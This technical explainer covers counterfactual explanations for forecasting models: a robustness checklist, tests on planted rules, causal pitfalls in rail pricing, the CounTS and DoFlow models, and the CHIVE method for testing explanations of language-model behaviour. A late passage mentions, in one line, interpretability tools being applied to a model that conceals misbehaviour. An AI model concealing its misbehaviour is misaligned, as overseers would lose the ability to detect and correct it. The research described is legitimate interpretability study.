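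Stability deserves more attention than it gets in the four standard measures. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) warns that counterfactual searches often exploit local weaknesses in a model's decision boundary. Even without such a weakness, if a search stops at the edge of the band, small input errors can push the forecast back out. In the three-input example with the band from 5 to 6.25, gradient descent stopped at a forecast of 5.05. If each input has random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of the noisy copies of that history give a forecast below 5. If the search had stopped in the middle of the band, practically none of the copies would give a forecast outside it.

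### A checklist for judging one result

The measures above are averages over many cases. After checking the optimiser's settings, someone with a single altered history can apply the same ideas as follows.

1. Run the fixed predictor on the exact history that the reader will see, after any rounding or decoding. Count the forecast steps inside the original band and the steps before the first miss.
2. Run it on the recorded history too. If most of that forecast was already inside the band, say so, and credit the search only with the difference.
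3. Find the smallest uniform shift that meets the target as well as the altered history does. If the shift is just as close, don't draw conclusions about timing.
4. Find the nearest real history whose forecast meets the target. If none exists, treat the new forecast as a guess outside familiar data.
5. Report the size of the edit in the original units: the largest change, the number of changed steps with the tolerance used, and the number of separate stretches they form.
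6. Add realistic measurement error to the altered history a hundred times, and report how often the forecast stays inside the band. If it often leaves, search again with a narrower band.
7. If a generator produced the history, use it as the starting point for a short search with a distance penalty. If a much smaller edit also works, report that one as well.
8. If the target is still out of reach, report the failure and how close the forecast came, and leave the size of the edit out of any comparison with successful results.

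## What an alternative history shows about the model

A successful search proves that the fixed predictor gives the target outcome for the alternative history it found. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) describes this as the strength of counterfactuals, because they are direct outputs of the model, but adds that they do not explain why the model makes a prediction.

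The proof covers only one alternative history. Other valid histories may exist, some closer to the original, and the predicted outcome may never occur in reality. Users usually also want to know how far back inputs affect the prediction, whether the model relies on a spurious cue, or what a shop should do differently. The search alone doesn't provide enough evidence to answer these questions.

### How far back the predictor looks

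If restoring day 2 to its recorded value lowers the new forecast, the predictor uses day 2, at least in that altered history. A general claim about the predictor's memory has to cover the other histories it will receive, so testing that claim takes many searches.

1. Draw a few hundred recorded histories from different seasons and products.
2. For each lag (the number of steps back from the newest input), let only the input at that lag change, within the range seen in the data. Find the largest rise and the largest fall in the forecast.
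3. Average the sizes of these movements over all the histories and plot them against the lag.

In the three-input predictor from the earlier sections, the weights from oldest to newest are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If recorded values are spread evenly between 0 and 6, an input can rise by 3 on average before it reaches the limit. The average largest rise in the forecast is therefore 3 for the newest input, 1.5 for the middle one and 0.75 for the oldest, so the plotted curve halves with each step back in time. Adam and gradient descent give the same curve because it shows changes in the forecast, whereas the sizes of the edits depend on the optimiser. In a deep network, each optimiser can get stuck in a different place, so it helps to run several and keep the largest change in the forecast.

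Changing one input at a time can miss effects that depend on several inputs together. Suppose a predictor computes $x_3 + x_1x_2$ and the record is $(0, 0, 1)$. Changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't affect the forecast, but raising both to 2 adds 4. Changing neighbouring inputs in blocks would reveal this effect, but not one that depends on two inputs far apart in the sequence.

Peaks in the curve at 7 and 14 days back would suggest that the predictor has learnt a weekly cycle. If it has, moving the weekly peaks in the history one day later should also move the forecast peaks one day later, a result that no search has optimised for. If the forecast peaks stay where they were, the predictor may take the day of the week from a calendar input or copy fixed positions.

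### Tests with a planted rule

Nobody knows in advance which past steps matter to a real network, so a convincing plot can still be wrong. Researchers can check a method on data generated from a known rule. Kinjo's searches passed such a test when their edits shrank further back in time at nearly the rate built into the simulated series.

Jingquan Yan and Hao Wang test CounTS, the predictor with built-in counterfactuals in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, on harder tasks. In their toy data, each series has twelve values, and only the first six affect the label. In their spike data, each series has three channels with random spikes, and the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in an "active" channel. The counterfactual target is for the label to switch 20 steps later. An ideal edit would remove the early spikes from the active channels,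 add a spike at the new time and leave the inactive channels unchanged.

Yan and Wang report the ratio of changes in relevant inputs to changes in irrelevant ones. The table converts their average ratios into approximate shares of the total change. The second column gives the share a method would reach if it spread its changes evenly over all inputs.

| Test | Even spread | Gradient search | CounTS |
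|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data, 6 of 12 inputs matter | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Spikes, 1 of 3 channels active | 33% | 41% | 42% |
| Spikes, 2 of 3 channels active | 67% | 69% | 70% |

CounTS scores best in every row, but both methods' results are close to those from spreading changes evenly across the inputs. On the toy data, the gradient search, a version of the 2017 method, made almost half of its changes to inputs that don't affect the label. A reader who took each edited input as evidence of a real relationship would often have been wrong.

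These figures do not show whether the search or the network was at fault. The rule was planted in the data, but a network trained on that data may have learnt a slightly different rule, including small weights on the six irrelevant inputs. If so, the edits correctly reflected what the network had learnt. Restoring the six inputs and running the network again would show which was at fault. A predictor with weights set by hand, such as the three-input predictor, avoids this problem because its rule is known exactly. Adam's equal edits failed to recover the halving in that predictor's rule.

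Claims about spurious cues also need evidence from many cases. MiCE's edit of the score from 7/10 to 4/10 showed only that the score could sway the classifier in one film review. To call the score a shortcut, an investigator would need to change only the score in several hundred reviews, count how often the label flips, and compare that rate with the rate for equally small edits elsewhere in the text.

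### Steps that change the forecaster's certainty

Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?*, look for influential steps without changing the recorded values. They work with forecasters that output a probability distribution. They fix a future period, slide the observed window forward through the record, and calculate how uncertain the forecast is at each position. A step is salient if observing it changes that uncertainty.

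Their measure of uncertainty is differential entropy. For a normal distribution over $d$ future values with covariance matrix $K$, it is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((2\pi e)^d \det K\big)$$

and the saliency at time $t$ is the square of the slope of $h$ over time. For a single future value, if the standard deviation falls from 4 to 1 as the window moves on, $h$ falls by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

Raman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated group conversation in which a listener's nod determines who will speak next. With a perfect forecaster, saliency peaked at frames 138 and 139, where the nod began, although the turn change came more than 40 frames later. With a trained network, the peak was far smaller but in the right place. Four common attribution methods missed it. Raman and colleagues say this comparison is unfair, because those methods explain single outputs and not whole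 distributions.

Every window contains real data, so the method never runs the network on an impossible history. However, its formula includes the spread of the forecast but not its mean, so an event that moves a forecast from 100 ± 5 to 150 ± 5 has zero saliency. A counterfactual search would find that event. The window also loses its oldest value whenever it gains a new one, so either value could be responsible for a change in entropy.

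In recordings of a cocktail party, the salient moments before someone left a group were those when that person looked away from it. This agrees with earlier research on leave-taking, but Raman and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about people that needs controlled experiments. Edits found by a counterfactual search should also be treated as hypotheses that need such experiments.

### Counterfactual or adversarial example

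An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The usual way to find one is to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta) = y'$$

With $x' = x + \delta$, this is the problem of finding the nearest counterfactual history. Attackers also use a second form, which moves the output as far as possible while limiting the size of $\delta$. Both forms use the same input gradient.

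People have proposed several ways to tell counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. One is purpose, since an attacker wants to deceive and an explainer wants to inform, but the same $x'$ could serve both. Another is visibility, since an attacker wants changes that nobody notices, whereas an explanation is useless if the reader cannot see the change. However, a search for explanations that rewards closeness also favours changes that are hard to notice. Realism separates some cases, but an attacker can use realistic inputs too.

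The most principled test of whether an altered input is adversarial is whether the model's new answer is wrong. If changing a few pixels makes a model label a panda a "gibbon", any viewer can see the mistake. But nobody knows what sales would have followed a history that never happened, so this test usually can't be applied to an altered sales history.

An example shows why an odd-looking history can still be a true finding. Suppose a predictor takes 100 days of sales and computes

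$$f(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_t x_t + 0.05\sum_t (-1)^t x_t$$

The first term is the average, and the second responds to any difference between even and odd days. For a flat history of 100 sales a day, the forecast is 100. Raising it to 105 with a uniform shift takes 5 extra sales every day. Adding 1 sale on even days and subtracting 1 on odd days also raises it to 105, because each even-day change adds 0.06 to the forecast and each odd-day change adds 0.04. Gradient descent finds a similar alternating pattern, with about 1.15 more sales on even days and 0.77 fewer on odd days.

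The zigzag accurately reflects the predictor's second term, though on a plot it looks like noise and a reader might dismiss it as an artefact of the optimiser. A smoothness penalty would have hidden the term. This flaw in the predictor could matter in practice if the shop began recording some of its sales a day late, every other day.

Ordinary variation affects this forecast much less than the zigzag does. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves it by only about 0.5, a tenth of the zigzag's effect, because noise rarely lines up with the pattern. The zigzag therefore identifies a weakness but does not explain the typical forecast. For a trained network, adding the same pattern to many other histories shows whether the network responds to it in general. Retraining from different random starts shows whether the response is specific to one set of weights. If it appears each time, the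 data or the architecture is the more likely source.

### Observing an event and bringing it about

A prediction can be accurate because an input causes the outcome, or because something else causes both. Suppose a rail operator sets each day's price the evening before. On busy days it charges 50 and sells 100 seats, and on quiet days it charges 30 and sells 40. On either kind of day, raising the price by 1 loses one sale.

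A forecaster that sees only the price learns the rule $3p - 50$, which fits every recorded day exactly. On a quiet day, a search for an input that gives a forecast of 70 seats raises the price from 30 to 40. This correctly describes the forecaster, but an operator who followed it as advice would sell 30 seats instead of 40. The price reflected expected demand, and raising it does not make the day busy.

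*Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer, 2024) reports this error in real models of rail demand. For one train, a transformer and a boosted-tree model that a company used in production both forecast sales accurately at the recorded prices. When Crasson and colleagues raised all the prices by 30 per cent, both models forecast higher sales. Across the test set, the tree model predicted higher sales from a price rise in 13 per cent of cases, and the transformer did so in 28 per cent.

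Their remedy trains three models. One predicts sales $Y$ from the context $W$ without the price, giving $m(W)$. A second predicts the price $T$ from the same context, giving $e(W)$. The third, $\theta$, learns the effect of the price from what the other two leave unexplained:

$$\big(Y - m(W) - (T - e(W))\,\theta(W)\big)^2$$

If the operator in the example had sometimes charged 48 or 52 on busy days, it would have sold 102 seats at 48 and 98 at 52. Unexplained sales of −2 would then accompany an unexplained price of +2, so $\theta = -1$, the true effect. If the operator had always charged exactly 50, there would be no unexplained price variation from which to estimate $\theta$. The method also assumes that $W$ contains everything that influences both price and demand.

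Crasson and colleagues tested the models on the effects of price changes as well as on their forecasts. They estimated the jump in sales each time a train's price changed, corrected it for the day of the week, and compared it with the jump each model predicted.

| Forecaster | Error of ordinary forecasts (root mean square) | Error of price effects (root mean square) | Error of price effects (mean absolute) |
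|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Transformer | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Causal transformer, linear price effect | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |

The model with the best ordinary forecasts was the worst at predicting the effects of price changes, so accuracy on held-out data is no evidence that a counterfactual history would work as advice. The causal transformer's advantage is less clear. It reduced the root-mean-square error by 36 per cent but not the mean absolute error, so it probably avoided a few large errors and was otherwise no better. On hospital data, where the outcome was blood pressure, the gains were about 1 to 6 per cent, mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

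Crasson and colleagues also had to withhold recent prices and sales from their causal models. Recent prices predict demand very well, but for the same reason they are misleading about the effect of a price change. A search over alternative histories edits inputs of this kind.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows the prize's location $\theta$ always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but never sees $\theta$.

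When the model observes the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there, so the chance of a prize is 1. Now suppose the model's own output decides which box to open. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to its history and again forecasts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the location. The right calculation leaves the belief about $\theta$ as it was:

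$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The symbol $do(a)$ means that someone took the action without knowing the location, so the action carries no information about the location. Ortega and colleagues stress that this calculation requires knowing the causal order. If opening a box placed the prize in it, the answer would be 1, even though the records would be the same.

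Editing a recorded history raises a third question. If the expert opened box 2, what would have happened if they had opened box 1 instead? The expert's choice shows that the prize was in box 2, so they would have found the frog in box 1.

| Question | Chance of a prize in box 1 |
|---|---|
| We see the expert open box 1 | 1 |
| We open box 1 without knowing the location | 1/2 |
| The expert opened box 2: what if it had been box 1? | 0 |

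A counterfactual search changes "box 2" to "box 1" in the history and runs the predictor, which then predicts a prize with certainty. This answers the question in the first row, although the word "counterfactual" suggests that it answers the one in the last row. The mistake disappears if the history also records the prize's location, because the predictor then doesn't have to infer the location from the choice.

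### Holding hidden conditions fixed

The answer in the last row comes from a standard three-step procedure in causal inference. *Abduction* infers the hidden conditions from what happened, *action* changes the chosen variable, and *prediction* works out the consequences with the hidden conditions unchanged. CounTS and a later model, DoFlow, build this procedure into a neural network.

CounTS has hidden variables that affect both the series and the outcome. In Yan and Wang's example, a network classifies the sleep stage of a 60-year-old from a breathing signal. Older people breathe less regularly and spend more of the night awake. A plain search for a signal that the network classifies as deep sleep may therefore produce the breathing of a younger person, which the patient cannot adopt. CounTS first infers a distribution over the hidden variables from the signal and its own prediction. It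 then uses gradients to search for a new signal that gives the target stage with those variables held fixed.

Using recordings from three sleep studies, Yan and Wang took two neighbouring half-minute segments and looked for input changes that would alter the predicted sleep stage of only the second. About 57 per cent of CounTS's changes fell in the second segment, compared with 54 per cent for the gradient search. Both methods reached the target stage in about 89 per cent of cases, so holding the hidden variables fixed barely affected the success rate here. It lowered the rate more on the toy data, where 70 per cent of CounTS's results reached the target, compared with 78 per cent for the gradient search.

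Yan and Wang prove that CounTS can identify the effect of changing the signal, given the correct distribution over the hidden variables. The proof therefore applies to a trained network only if it has learnt that distribution. In the rail example, a model with hidden busy days would fit the records as well as one in which passengers like high prices.

*DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) instead recovers the hidden part of each recorded value. Suppose a shop's sales equal half of yesterday's advertising plus an unobserved amount $u$. If advertising was 4 and sales were 5, $u$ must have been 3. Had advertising been 6, sales would have been $3 + 3 = 6$. A forecast that used only the average of $u$, which is 1, would be 4. DoFlow uses an invertible network for each variable. The network works through the series step by step, encoding each recorded value given the real past and then decoding the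 same code given the altered past.

The guarantee that this recovers the true alternative depends on several assumptions. The user must supply the correct graph of which variables affect which, and every effect must take at least one time step. No hidden factor may influence two variables, so the rail example breaks this assumption unless the operator records which days are busy. Each value must also either always rise or always fall as its hidden part increases. The rule $y = |x - u|$ doesn't meet this requirement. If $x = 0$ and $y = 2$ were recorded, $u$ could be 2 or −2, so changing $x$ to 1 could give $y = 1$ or $y = 3$.

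Wu and colleagues tested DoFlow on simulated systems with three kinds of causal graph. Its errors were 0.11 to 0.19 for counterfactual series. For planned interventions, where no recorded outcome reveals the hidden part, its errors were 0.36 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 1.05 for a recurrent network adapted to the same task. Three of the six simulations fell outside the guarantee, but their counterfactual errors were only slightly higher. However, DoFlow received the correct graph in every case. Counterfactual errors can't be measured this way on real data, because nobody observes the series that did not happen.

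CounTS allows for hidden common causes, but its results depend on how well it infers them. DoFlow assumes there are none, and its recovery theorem relies on that assumption. CounTS searches for a history that reaches a target, whereas DoFlow computes what follows from a change the user specifies. DoFlow leaves the observed context period unchanged and alters only later values. Both are new models, so neither can explain a predictor already in use.

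### Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs

A reader who has learned something about the predictor from an explanation should be able to forecast what the predictor will do with other inputs. Valid histories can differ greatly in how well they enable this. For the three-input predictor and the target of 5.625, suppose a reader assumes that the size of each edit is proportional to the strength of the input.

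| Edit shown to the reader | Inferred effect of one unit in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Adam: 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Smallest total change: 0, 0, 2.625 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

Only the first edit lets this reader predict the effect of any new change. The third gives correct information about the newest input but none about the others.

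Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply the same standard to language models. Their system, CHIVE, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, edits prompts by reasoning about them, without gradients. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script incorrectly, giving the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b".

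CHIVE works in four steps.

1. It runs the target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. An independent judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

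CHIVE's third step generalises from a single counterfactual to a rule. In the Gemma case, "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The explanation is that names suggesting a range mislead the model, and it rests on several edits that could have contradicted it.

Because a language model wrote such explanations, Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured outcomes to decide what is true. They count a claim that an edit changes the behaviour as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are about edits that the agent had selected as promising, so they are not obviously wrong.

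Thirty responses per prompt make these labels fairly reliable. If an edit had no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, chance would produce a difference of at least 50 percentage points in fewer than 1 in 5,000 comparisons. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 10 responses per prompt. At that sample size, chance would produce a difference that large in about 1 in 25 comparisons.

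The main experiment tested tools that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A predictor agent read a transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some agents could make up to five calls to one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This held for both target models, for predictor agents from three companies, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

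The tools' output improved some of the agents' answers and worsened others. The output nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Knowing that a network represents something is evidently not enough to predict how the network would behave without it.

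Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog that the behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas Anthropic uses these tools on harder cases, such as a model that conceals misbehaviour. They still advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

CHIVE did not test gradient-based counterfactual histories, but its design would suit them. One group of readers would see a recorded history and its forecast, and a second group would also see the altered history. Both would then predict how the forecast responds to new edits, including some that seem important but have no effect. If the second group predicted no better, the altered history would still be valid, but it would not have given those readers an explanation they could use.

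Karvonen and colleagues also trained two language models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The training improved their predictions on new investigations and on a task they had not trained for, in which a prompt contains a suggested answer and the model has to predict whether removing the suggestion would change its response. Earlier work had mostly trained and tested on such planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Similarly, a method for explaining forecasts could recover a planted rule but fall short on real series.
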